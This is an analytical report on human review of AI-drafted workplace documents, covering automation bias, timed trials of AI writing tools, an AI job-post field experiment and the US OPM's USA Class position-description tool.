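The experiment with the most relevant documents took place in the private sector. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the design in January 2026. Human resources managers reviewed documents such as job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed documents such as budgets. Both sets contained planted errors. Managers in the same field saw the same drafts, and only the supposed author differed: an AI tool, a human employee, or "ALEX-3, an AI employee" under the manager's supervision.

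BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that, among more than 1,200 managers, those who thought an AI employee had written the draft found 18% fewer errors. The comparison group thought they were checking a human's work, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). The 18% is a relative drop, so if managers found half the errors in drafts they thought were a human's, they would have found 41% in those they thought were ALEX-3's. Lijo's formula needs a detection rate, which can't be calculated from the relative drop alone.

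The drop also seems to come from a minority of the participants. The State of Brand reports it for managers whose organisations had already put AI agents on their organisation charts. Just over 20% of managers worked in such organisations, according to Fortune (2026). If that share holds for all 1,200 participants, each version of the experiment had only about 80 such managers. Companies that choose to list AI agents as staff may also differ in other ways that affect how their managers review. The full paper, which HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* identifies as *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, came out in July 2026.

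A weaker sense of responsibility plausibly explains the drop. BCG reports that with the "employee" label, managers' sense of their own accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. That would fit Lijo's model, in which reviewers check less when the harm falls on someone else. The drafts were identical, so their quality can't explain the difference. An office can easily avoid this problem by calling the AI a tool.

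### Why reviewers miss errors

Biro and Ratwani suggest several psychological reasons the physicians missed errors, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Every physician in their experiment reviewed AI drafts, so it can't separate these causes, and the evidence for each comes from other studies.

Much of the early work on automation bias used simulated flying. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked people to monitor instruments, some with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed such mistakes to how people divide their attention. A reviewer with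 other work waiting looks least closely at whatever the machine usually gets right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites similar evidence for AI, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Fluent wording can also make errors harder to notice. The software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for a self-help website meant to reduce requests for IT support. The proposal had no plan for getting staff to use the site, and it measured success by visits instead of by a fall in requests. Reviewers who read a version polished by AI were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure than those who read a rough version.

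They also spent 62% more time on the polished version, whereas over-trust alone would have made them faster. If the extra time went into looking for problems, polish makes errors harder to find, which means a larger κ in Lijo's formula. But the polished text may have been longer or denser. Managers and workers over 45 noticed the flaws about equally often in both versions, which is reassuring for offices where experienced staff do the reviewing. Atlassian ran the study itself and had a language model code the written answers. The flaws were also weaknesses in a plan, and finding those takes a different kind of reading from finding a false date or figure.

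A third cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* quotes researchers who found that physicians' replies resembled the AI drafts they started from, and that physicians agreed with each other more when they had a draft. The researchers suspected that the physicians were adopting the model's judgement along with its wording. Similarly, a manager who receives a position description with six duties may improve the wording of all six without checking whether any duties are missing. But replies would also become more alike if the drafts were good and the physicians rightly kept them. To show that anchoring causes missed errors, an experiment would need faulty drafts and a comparison group that worked without drafts. Biro and Ratwani's team had no such group, and some of their physicians might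 have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a draft.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

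The total number of misses still fell, from 3.5% of all images in the first condition to 0.3% in the last. If reviewers of text behave the same way, better drafts will still reduce the number of missed errors, but by a smaller proportion than they reduce the errors in the drafts. A detection rate measured on frequent errors would also overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch when errors are rare. This effect may partly explain the physicians' misses, since Medical Economics quotes the researchers as suspecting that vigilance dropped because most of the drafts were sound. The luggage percentages don't carry over to letters, though, because searching an image for a known object is quite different from reading for an unknown mistake.

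### How well people check human writing

Reviewers can miss about two thirds of the errors in work written by people, so a detection rate of one third is not in itself evidence against AI drafting. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent test papers, each with nine major planted errors, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, or 29%, and no more than three in either of the next two.

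Reviewers do better on simpler material. In Panko's (1999) *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, students working alone found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. Neither study involved AI, so people evidently miss a good share of errors regardless of who or what made them, and automation bias can't explain all of the physicians' two thirds. An experiment could estimate how much it does explain by giving two groups the same faulty replies and telling one group that a colleague wrote them. The managers' experiment was similar, and the drop that BCG reports is tied to the "employee" label rather than to AI authorship in general.

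Switching to AI drafts may still weaken the check because the reviewer may know less about the job. Someone who writes a position description by hand has to read the file and talk to the manager first, but a person given a finished draft can review it without doing either. The *BMJ* reviewers were in the same position, judging a study they hadn't carried out.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a set of scientific papers with contradictions inserted by a language model. Human raters examined 50 of these and found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences. A reviewer who notices the poor fit may find the error without understanding it, but a real error in a fluent draft has no such clue.

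Reviewers may leave other planted errors uncorrected because they think the errors don't matter. The *RadMatch* researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they listed to be insignificant. Some of the physicians may also have seen the typing error in the medicine's name and left it because the patient would understand it. A published detection rate, like a draft error rate, is therefore useful to an office only if it covers the errors that matter there.

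The physicians may also have been less careful than usual because a bad reply could not harm a patient. In that case, the experiment would overstate how many errors physicians miss in practice. But it would understate the number if a real workload makes them less accurate, which it may, since primary care physicians receive almost 50 messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani, and the experiment had only 18. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

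Errors were also frequent, appearing in four of 18 replies (22%). That is about three times the share of dangerous replies that Shan Chen and colleagues found with GPT-4. AI-drafted notes had higher error rates. Biro and Ratwani's team found errors in 31 of 44 drafts in their note-taking test, and Fox and colleagues found them in 31% of drafts in their census of medical notes. An office with errors in about 31% of its drafts could reasonably start by assuming that its reviewers catch a third of the errors, and would then release about one document in five with an error. An office with much better drafts should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the errors.

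## Timed comparisons of writing with and without AI

Whether missed errors cancel a time saving depends on how large the saving is. Researchers have measured the saving by timing people who do the same work with and without AI. Most also judged the quality of the result, but few counted the errors left in it. Lijo could therefore calculate a break-even error cost (the later cost per missed error at which the saving disappears) for only one of nine published results.

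### Tasks that needed little fact-checking

The best-known early trial ran in January and February 2023, when ChatGPT still used GPT-3.5. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks each, such as a press release, a brief report or a delicate email. Before the second task, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it. The others took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. Experienced people from the same occupations, who didn't know which texts involved AI, graded the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher.

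The ChatGPT group spent little time on review. A third said they submitted the first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Participants who edited longer didn't get higher grades, and the finished texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output.

Skipping the check did no visible harm because the tasks didn't require precise facts. Noy and Zhang considered testing factual accuracy, but thought it would make the tasks artificial or require more fact-checking than they could pay for. They expected the need to check facts to reduce the time saved in real jobs. In their experiment, 11 more minutes of checking per document would have cancelled out the time saved.

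Consultants using GPT-4 later in 2023 got a similar result. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked through up to 18 small tasks about launching a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those without AI took 84 minutes to reach the last task. Those with GPT-4 took 61 minutes, or 65 if they had also received a short overview of prompt writing. Graders scored the work done with GPT-4 about a third higher. These tasks, too, rewarded ideas and persuasive writing more than accuracy.

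The time saving was less clear in a pilot trial of a newer model. *AI and the future of work*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that 500 people recruited online did workplace tasks, some with a language model released in early 2025 and some without. Those with AI produced work that scored 25% higher, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

The AI Security Institute also reports that people with AI scored 61% more points per minute. If they scored 25% more points in total, they must have taken about 22% less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). The trial was probably too small to confirm a saving of that size.

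The results also varied by task. When explaining information to others, people with AI finished 42% faster, with no significant change in quality. Their technical specifications were 23% better, but they drafted them no faster. On a planning task, they showed no significant gain in speed or quality. AI graders scored the answers, and people checked some of the scores. A total score doesn't show how many answers contained a serious error.

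### A task chosen to defeat GPT-4

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but their interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the task beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion from the same material without substantial human guidance.

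| Group | Average minutes | Correct recommendation | Coherence score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 alone | 30.9 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 26.2 | 60.0% | 7.3 |

The group with the overview saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Using AI on this task therefore saved time overall only if the firm could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245). The group with GPT-4 alone saved 6.8 minutes and gave 13.9 more wrong answers per hundred, so its limit was about 49 minutes (6.8 / 0.139).

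That limit is low, because redoing the analysis by hand takes 38 minutes, which leaves ten to notice the mistake, tell the client and reverse anything the client has already done. The estimate is imprecise. If the sampling errors in the time and accuracy results are unrelated, the published standard errors give a range of roughly 27 to 81 minutes for the group with the overview. Even 81 minutes would be little time to correct a decision that a company had acted on.

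Consultants who received the overview finished 4.7 minutes faster than those with GPT-4 alone and were wrong more often, although the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. An office that trains staff to write better prompts may get drafts sooner and conclude that the training worked. It would need to audit some finished documents to find out whether staff were also checking less.

The coherence scores suggest that a second reader wouldn't easily catch the mistakes. The graders judged how clear and well argued each recommendation was, without knowing the right answer. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without. Wrong answers written with AI therefore scored roughly 7, while correct answers written without it averaged 6.0. A supervisor who judged the recommendations by how well they read would tend to prefer the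 wrong answers written with AI to the correct ones written without it.

The consultants had some reason to be careful, because their results could affect their bonuses. But no client would act on a wrong answer, so the light checking could be due either to low stakes or to too much trust in the AI.

GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current model might solve this case, so the 48 minutes can't be used as a general figure for AI drafting. The same problem can still arise when the obvious source looks complete but a less obvious one contradicts it. For example, a standard template for a position description may list duties that, according to the manager's notes, the post no longer has.

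### Police reports timed until submission

Police reports are closer to official casework because prosecutors and courts rely on the facts in them. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, of Draft One, a tool that used GPT-4 to write reports from body-camera audio. The trial assigned 42 officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual, and took times for 755 reports from the department's records system. Each time ran from when an officer opened a report to when the officer sent it for review, so it included the officer's own checks and corrections.

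Adams and colleagues found no significant time saving from Draft One. Their main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, but a few reports took so long that the estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. Their analysis without the 5% of reports that took longest is more informative. Officers without the tool averaged 47 minutes and those with it took about 3 minutes more, and the confidence interval excludes any saving larger than about 4 minutes. Axon, which sells Draft One, had publicised an officer's statement that the tool cut report-writing time by 82%.

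Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Officers spend much of the time entering details of each person and each piece of evidence into separate fields, which the tool doesn't do. Many also already had templates for common incidents, so writing the narrative was quicker than it might seem. Both reasons could apply to a personnel office that writes position descriptions from standard wording and then enters the details in a records system.

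The trial didn't measure the quality of the reports. In the later study described by the ACLU, police managers rated reports less accurate when they were written with the same tool, and found no reliable improvement in overall quality. The two studies used different reports, so their results can't be combined to calculate a break-even error cost, but neither gives a reason to expect a gain.

Some police departments report large time savings. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took 8 minutes with the AI tool Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED, a public broadcaster. This comparison could mislead if officers use the tool mainly for simple incidents, or if the times include only writing the narrative. Anchorage's police department dropped the tool after a three-month trial. The department's deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the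 savings, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

A different tool appears to have slowed police work in England. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, studied a system at Hertfordshire Constabulary that drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. The system produced a draft in two or three minutes, but when officers used it, the call and paperwork together took 54 minutes longer for incidents that led to an investigation and 14 minutes longer for others. The average increase was 18.5 minutes.

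Officers had to check for details the tool had invented, such as a witness's hair colour or the weather. In one statement, the tool wrote that a man took a woman's phone and ended her emergency call, but in the officer's version the man knocked it out of her hand. Officers also had to disclose earlier versions of the AI's text if a case went to court. Some told Walley and Glasspoole-Bird that colleagues were rechecking the statements later.

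This was not a randomised trial, and officers may have used the tool on more complicated incidents. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also think the longer calls may reflect greater care in collecting information. They evaluated only the first version of the tool, which its developers had replaced by the time the evaluation came out.

### First drafts that still need expert work

The largest saving comes from drug applications, but it covers only the time to a first draft. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, by staff of the drug company Takeda and the software firm Weave, covers summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two past applications to test a new drug in people. Weave's tool, based on GPT-4 Turbo, drafted the two sets of summaries in 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Experienced writers at Takeda estimated that each set would have taken about 100 hours by hand, but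 nobody had timed the original work. The AI drafting times also don't seem to include the time a writer and an engineer spent adjusting the tool's instructions beforehand, using reports from the same applications.

The drafts were far from ready to submit: they were three to five times too long, and 35% of the summaries lacked essential facts about the study's design. An experienced writer would have had to cut, reorganise and complete the drafts, and nobody measured how long that would take. The tool would still save time if finishing the first set took less than about 96 hours, so the saving could be anything from nearly all of the 100 hours to none.

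The error assessment in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* is also flawed. The paper reports no critical errors, which it defines as mistakes likely to change how a regulator interprets the results. Its two examples are leaving out a required analysis of the doses given to the animals and wrongly stating the highest dose that caused no harm. Yet its detailed findings show that every draft omitted the required analysis, and that the drafts assigned "no harm" doses to test-tube studies, where the concept doesn't apply. A reader who relied on the headline result would conclude that the drafts needed much less checking than they did.

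A complete check could easily use up the time saved. The first application drew on 18,870 pages of source reports, so the 96 hours saved amount to about 18 seconds per page. Checking only the most important claims would take much less time, provided the reviewer knew which claims those were and which ones were missing.

Physicians in a much smaller study did check everything and reported no significant saving in time and effort. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, asked three physicians to review 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with long-term illnesses. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the drafts, and charts beside the text showed the data behind each section. The physicians estimated that they changed about 8% of the content. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.8 out of 10, where 5 meant no difference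 from writing by hand.

Zhang and colleagues argue that physicians have to verify the whole report, however good the draft is, because they are responsible for what they send. The result fits that explanation but doesn't test it. A test would have to vary how much responsibility the reviewer carries. Nobody timed the reviews, and the statement that a report takes at least 15 minutes by hand is only a rough guide. The three physicians also disagreed, giving average ratings of 4.0, 5.0 and 5.4.

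The study shows why an office shouldn't estimate review time from the number of edits. A reviewer who changes one sentence in twelve may have checked the other eleven just as carefully. The small number of edits also doesn't prove that the reports were correct, because no independent reader looked for errors the physicians missed.

### Why the results differ

| Work | Time by hand | Change with AI | When the clock stopped | Did the writer need to verify facts? |
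|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short writing tasks | 27 minutes | 40% less | Writer submitted the text | Hardly |
| Consultants' brand recommendation | 38 minutes | 18% to 30% less | Consultant submitted the answer | Yes, but many missed the key details |
| Police reports (longest 5% excluded) | 47 minutes | No significant change | Officer sent the report for review | Yes |
| Drug application summaries | About 100 hours (estimated) | 96% to 97% less | Tool finished the first draft | Yes, after the clock stopped |
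| Reports for patients | At least 15 minutes (estimated) | No significant change (rated, not timed) | No clock | Yes, everything |

The drug application study would have found a smaller saving if it had timed the work until the summaries were ready to submit. The other trials also stopped timing before all the work was done. For example, when a police supervisor sends a report back, the supervisor has already spent time reading it, and the officer has to spend more time on it.

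A programming trial that Lijo reanalysed is one of the few with figures for time spent on corrections after a review. Developers who used AI spent 14.9 minutes per task on these corrections, compared with 9.7 minutes for those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but an office that timed work only until staff first handed it in would have no record of those minutes.

The need to check facts reduces the time saved only if people actually check them. The consultants had interview notes to check against and still finished faster with AI, partly because many accepted a wrong answer. The physicians say they checked everything and saved no significant amount of time.

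The time a document takes to write by hand limits how much time AI can save. A physician who can write a report in 15 minutes saves no time if the AI draft takes 15 minutes to check. An expert who spends 50 hours correcting a draft of a document that would take 100 hours to write still saves half the time. The limit depends only on the part of the job that the tool takes over. As a hypothetical example, suppose an officer spends 47 minutes on a police report, including 20 minutes writing the narrative. Halving the writing time saves 10 minutes, but five minutes of extra checking reduces the saving to five.

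The effect of AI also depends on the writer's skill. In the trial by Noy and Zhang, people who had written poorly on the first task produced better work with ChatGPT, while strong writers kept their high grades, and both groups saved about 10 minutes. In Hertfordshire, officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties reported the largest time savings. Experienced officers reported smaller savings because they spent longer correcting the drafts. Good writers seem to save time when the draft is already acceptable, but to lose much of that saving when they have to bring it up to their own standard.

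AI probably saves less time on difficult official documents than published averages suggest. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found productivity gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Zeinali and colleagues measured a 23% saving on longer professional tasks with 2026 models. That is near the bottom of the range for controlled trials, even though the models were far more capable than those in most earlier studies.

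## Job descriptions: a field experiment and a federal drafting tool

Most timed trials end when the writer hands in the document, so they can't show how well the document works in use. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, followed real job posts from the employer's first click to the hire. Employers who could get an AI draft wrote faster and published more posts but did not hire more people.

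USA Class, the US government's AI tool for position descriptions, works in a similar way. A manager briefly describes the job, a language model expands the description, and people check the result. Exact wording matters more in an official position description than in a job post, which is an advertisement.

### AI drafts for new employers

The experiment ran on a large online labour market where businesses hire freelancers for computer work such as programming or data entry. Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, 181,962 newly registered employers began to post their first job. The site randomly chose about half of them and let each choose whether to start with AI. Employers who chose AI described the job in a sentence or two, and a language model turned this into a post of about 100 words with a list of skills. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers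 use AI to write job posts*.

One employer asked for someone to build an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business media. The draft restated the request and listed five skills, including attention to detail and time management. It didn't name the publications or the search term because the employer hadn't provided them.

Employers chose the AI draft for 75% of the posts where they had the option. The page with the draft included the advice to "take time to review your job post and make it your own", but most employers changed very little. Wiles and Horton compared each published post with its AI draft using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. Posts by employers who took the draft averaged 0.89.

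The average overlap between the AI draft and the employer's post was 0.65 for everyone offered AI, including those who declined, and 0.30 for the comparison group. Employers in the comparison group never saw a draft, but the researchers generated one for each of their posts, so 0.30 is roughly the overlap between two independent texts about the same job. The 0.65 looks a little low, because if three quarters of posts scored 0.89 and the rest about 0.3, the average would be 0.74. The published averages may cover slightly different sets of posts.

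Employers could also click a button to have the AI add more details, but they did so for only 2% of posts. MIT Sloan reports that most employers who used AI accepted the draft without edits.

### More posts but no more hires

Wiles and Horton revised *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), and some of the figures changed slightly. The 15% in the table comes from MIT Sloan's article on the later version.

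| Effect of offering AI drafts | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published a post | About 20% more (from 25% to 30% of employers) | 19% more |
| Time spent writing a post | 40% less in the abstract, 44% less in the detailed results (from 8.1 to 4.5 minutes) | 44% less |
| Posts that led to a hire | 18% less likely (from 19.2% to 15.7% of posts) | 15% less likely |
| Total hires | No change (4.8% of employers in both groups) | No change |
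| Cost to jobseekers | 106,565 more applications | Losses six times the employers' time savings |

The writing time runs from the employer's first click to publication, so the 4.5 minutes include any review. Some of the difference may come from employers who wrote in a hurry and would have given up without AI. But even if their posts took no time, the other posts would average about 5.5 minutes, still 32% less than 8.1.

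The result for total hires is fairly precise. The 2024 figures exclude a rise or fall of more than about 4%.

Jobseekers sent 475,585 applications to employers with the AI option and 369,020 to employers without it. This is about 109 applications for each employer who made a hire in the first group and 84 in the second. Each application on this site includes a cover letter and a proposed price.

The employers' savings were small by comparison. If AI saved 3.6 minutes on each of the roughly 27,600 posts in the group offered it, employers saved about 99,000 minutes, or 56 seconds for each of the 106,565 additional applications. If an application took longer than that on average, jobseekers lost more time than employers saved.

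An employer who counted only the minutes spent writing would consider the tool a success. The employer gets all the time saved by skipping the review, while applicants who never hear back lose most of the time wasted by a vague post. In Lijo's model, a reviewer in that position has little reason to check.

### Less serious employers or less specific posts

Wiles and Horton offer two explanations for the missing hires. Easier writing may have brought in employers who weren't serious about hiring, and AI drafts may have described jobs less precisely, so that the people who applied were a worse fit.

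The hiring figures alone can't separate the two explanations, because less serious employers could account for the whole result. If the offer of AI discouraged nobody from posting, about 18% of the posts in the AI group would not otherwise have existed. If none of these led to a hire and the other posts did as well as they would have without the offer, the share of posts leading to a hire would fall from 19.2% to 15.7%, exactly the fall reported in the 2024 version.

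But some of the roughly 5,000 additional posts probably led to hires. If the additional posts succeeded half as often as ordinary posts, the success rate of the other posts must have dropped from 19.2% to about 17% to leave total hires unchanged. That would mean something about the drafts reduced the success of posts by employers who did want to hire.

Employers' behaviour gives some support to the first explanation. Those offered AI sent 8% fewer invitations to freelancers per post, and 16% fewer messages to applicants. The messages are weaker evidence, because employers would also message fewer applicants if the applicants were a poor fit. Invitations don't depend on how well applicants fit, though an employer with more applications has less need to invite anyone.

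To test the second explanation, Wiles and Horton used another OpenAI model to convert each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each post was to all the others. The average similarity rose from 0.753 to 0.767, an increase of about a tenth of the gap between the most unusual post (0.67) and the most typical (0.81). Posts could also become more alike because one model wrote them in one style, even if they contained as much information as before.

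They also found that posts in the AI group shared slightly more of their applicants with other posts. This fits the idea that vague posts attract the same people, but they acknowledge that it may simply be because those posts received more applications. The AI group's applicants were no worse in general. The site recommended 30.5% of them to employers based on their records, compared with 29.6% in the other group. So if applicants caused the problem, it was because they fit the job poorly, not because they were low quality.

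MIT Sloan also reports that with AI, a serious employer's post no longer stood out. Without AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote more, and jobseekers took a long post as a sign that the employer was serious. With AI, posts were all about the same length, and those that took the least time attracted more applicants.

The evidence that AI led less serious employers to post jobs is therefore fairly good, and the evidence that vaguer text reduced hiring is suggestive. The 2024 abstract makes the stronger claim that AI reduced hiring even for jobs that would otherwise have been filled. An experiment with experienced employers could test that claim better. They already publish 92% of the posts they start, so AI could add few posts by employers who weren't serious. Any large fall in hiring would then have to come from the text.

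### A fault that fact-checking can't find

If vaguer text did reduce hiring, the employers' review failed even though it let through no false statements. The person who wanted the Excel database did need someone with strong knowledge of Excel, so a reviewer who compared every line with the employer's request would have found nothing to correct. Both the request and the draft lacked the useful details. In MIT Sloan's example, an employer might need a programmer with at least four years' experience who knows Python and Julia, but the AI would ask for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering.

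This error of omission is unusual because the employers already knew what the job involved. Williams argues that a lawyer, by contrast, can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. To notice the problem, an employer had to go beyond checking that each sentence was true and ask whether an unsuitable person could read the post and reasonably apply.

The omission was harder to notice because the typical post was longer. The median length rose from 56 words to 88, while the average stayed close to 100 because very long posts became rarer. An employer who would have written two bare sentences now had a short paragraph and a bulleted list of skills, and might reasonably have thought the longer post more informative.

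The AI option also changed which skills employers asked for. Posts for administrative work listed about 0.4 fewer skills than the comparison group's 4.8, and software posts listed 0.3 more than the comparison group's 4.5. The counts don't show which lists matched the jobs better.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones write much better. But no model can identify the publications an employer has in mind unless the employer provides that information. A tool could prompt the employer for it. This site instead instructed the model to write the post immediately, and even to choose the job's size, duration and level of expertise. A newer model with the same instructions might write a more convincing post with the same gaps.

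AI help seems to work better when the person supplies the content. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, in which people who had help improving the writing in their résumés were 8% more likely to get hired. The résumés already contained the facts, and the software improved the wording. The comparison suggests that an office should have the manager write down the duties before the AI drafts anything, but it doesn't prove that the source of the content made the difference, because the two experiments studied opposite sides of the market.

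### How USA Class builds a position description

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, developed USA Class with the contractor Excella. Since May 2026, it has been available at no extra charge to every agency that uses OPM's hiring system, USA Staffing. OPM's *Release 26.16* (2026) describes a button on the hiring manager's dashboard that opens the tool.

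USA Class retrieves related documents and gives them to OpenAI's language models as material for the draft. The collection it searches includes earlier position descriptions, job announcements and OPM's grading standards. Excella's *USA Class* (2026) reports that the collection holds more than 300,000 documents.

The work has four stages:

1. **Position Details.** The manager answers questions about the job's purpose, main tasks and required expertise. The manager can also upload an existing description, either to keep its wording or to use it as a reference.
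2. **Major Duties.** The AI suggests duties. The manager and a classifier, a specialist in grading federal jobs, edit them and enter the percentage of working time each one takes. A classifier has to approve the duties before the next stage.
3. **Factor Levels.** The AI writes a statement for each of the nine factors that determine the grade. The classifier can move sliders to change the level of difficulty or responsibility that the text describes.
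4. **PD Builder.** The classifier adds the official title, grade, introduction and references, reviews the whole document and exports it to Word.

The agency then reviews and approves the description outside the tool, following its usual process. At the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, for example, managers sign and date the cover sheet to verify that the description is accurate, according to the service's *HRDG 4511*.

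OPM's *Roles and Responsibilities* assigns the checks inside the tool. Managers, who should know the position directly, must confirm that the duties are accurate. Team leads, usually senior classifiers, can send back duties that aren't ready for grading. Classifiers develop the factor statements and enter the title, job series (the occupation the position belongs to) and grade. For now, the tool covers only non-supervisory jobs that agencies can grade with the nine factors and a single standard.

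Users can upload organisation charts and other supporting files, but OPM warns that the AI doesn't read them. It passes them on as attachments, and users have to compare the draft with them. A manager could easily assume that the AI does read them. If an uploaded chart shows the post reporting to a team leader but the draft says it reports to the director, only a person who opens the chart will find the conflict.

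### From nine factors to a pay grade

Under the Factor Evaluation System, the classifier chooses a level for each factor, adds up the points and converts the total into a grade on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office staff. The table shows OPM's general point scale and an invented job.

| Factor | Points available | Invented job |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge the job requires | 50 to 1,850 | 1,250 |
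| 2. Supervisory controls (how closely a supervisor directs the work) | 25 to 650 | 450 |
| 3. Guidelines (how much judgement they leave) | 25 to 650 | 275 |
| 4. Complexity | 25 to 450 | 225 |
| 5. Scope and effect of the work | 25 to 450 | 150 |
| 6. Personal contacts | 10 to 110 | 60 |
| 7. Purpose of contacts | 20 to 220 | 50 |
| 8. Physical demands | 5 to 50 | 5 |
| 9. Work environment | 5 to 50 | 5 |

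The invented job scores 2,470 points. Totals from 2,355 to 2,750 are graded GS-11, and GS-12 starts at 2,755. Overstating the required knowledge by one level would add 300 points and make the job a GS-12, while overstating the scope of the work by one level would add only 75 points and leave it at GS-11. A classifier with limited time should therefore check the required knowledge most carefully.

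An error there can also affect the rest of the draft, because the user's choices for the first factor influence what the AI writes for the other eight. The nine statements may then agree with each other and with the wrong grade, so a reviewer who looks only for contradictions won't find the error.

The sliders add a similar problem. A classifier is supposed to determine the level from the duties, but someone who wants a GS-12 could raise the level and have the AI write text to match. People could always inflate a description by hand, but the tool makes it quicker and produces text that closely follows the wording of the standard.

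### "Ready to use" or "a starting point"

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, announced the wider release on 4 May 2026. In *Hiring is hard*, Kupor (2026) wrote that every factor level and position description the tool generates is "accurate, compliant, and ready to use". In its instructions to users, OPM calls the output "a starting point for user review". Before using the tool, users must also accept that it "may sometimes produce incorrect or biased information" and that they are responsible for validating its output.

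Kupor describes the process more cautiously than that one phrase suggests. In the same post, he says the manager refines the draft and a classifier reviews it before it becomes final. In an interview for FedScoop's *OPM applies AI to modernize federal job description, retirement processes*, he called the output "at least a draft". His post says the tool is accurate because OPM built it on the official grading standards. This could make the text follow the standards closely, but the standards don't describe what a particular employee will do all day.

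Excella, the contractor, writes that the tool turns plain language into "fully classified" position descriptions, but OPM says the tool does not classify positions or determine their final series, title or grade. A manager who relied on Excella's version might think the grading was complete before a classifier had reviewed the description.

These differences matter because reviewers who over-trust a tool check too briefly and miss more errors, as Lijo's formula shows. Nobody has measured whether Kupor's statement leads federal managers to over-trust the tool, but OPM could easily avoid the risk by using the wording of its user instructions everywhere.

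### Which errors each reviewer could find

Reviewers need different things to notice different kinds of errors in a position description. The examples below are hypothetical because OPM hasn't published a list of the tool's mistakes.

| What the reviewer needs | Example of an error | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | The time percentages add up to 110%, or two duties repeat each other | Any careful reader |
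| The grading standard | The text claims a higher level of knowledge than the standard gives for these duties | The classifier |
| Knowledge of the actual job | The draft includes a duty the post doesn't have, or leaves out one that takes a third of the week | The manager or the employee |

Software could find many of the errors in the first row, but people need training to find those in the second. For example, Graduate School USA's *The 9 Factors That Define Federal Job Classification* explains that the grade depends on the duties, not the person doing them, so a draft shouldn't earn points because its author has an able employee in mind. The right standard may also change. OPM has started a review that will eventually cover more than 600 job series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026). As standards change, some older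 descriptions in the tool's collection will become outdated, and drafts that borrow from them could be outdated too.

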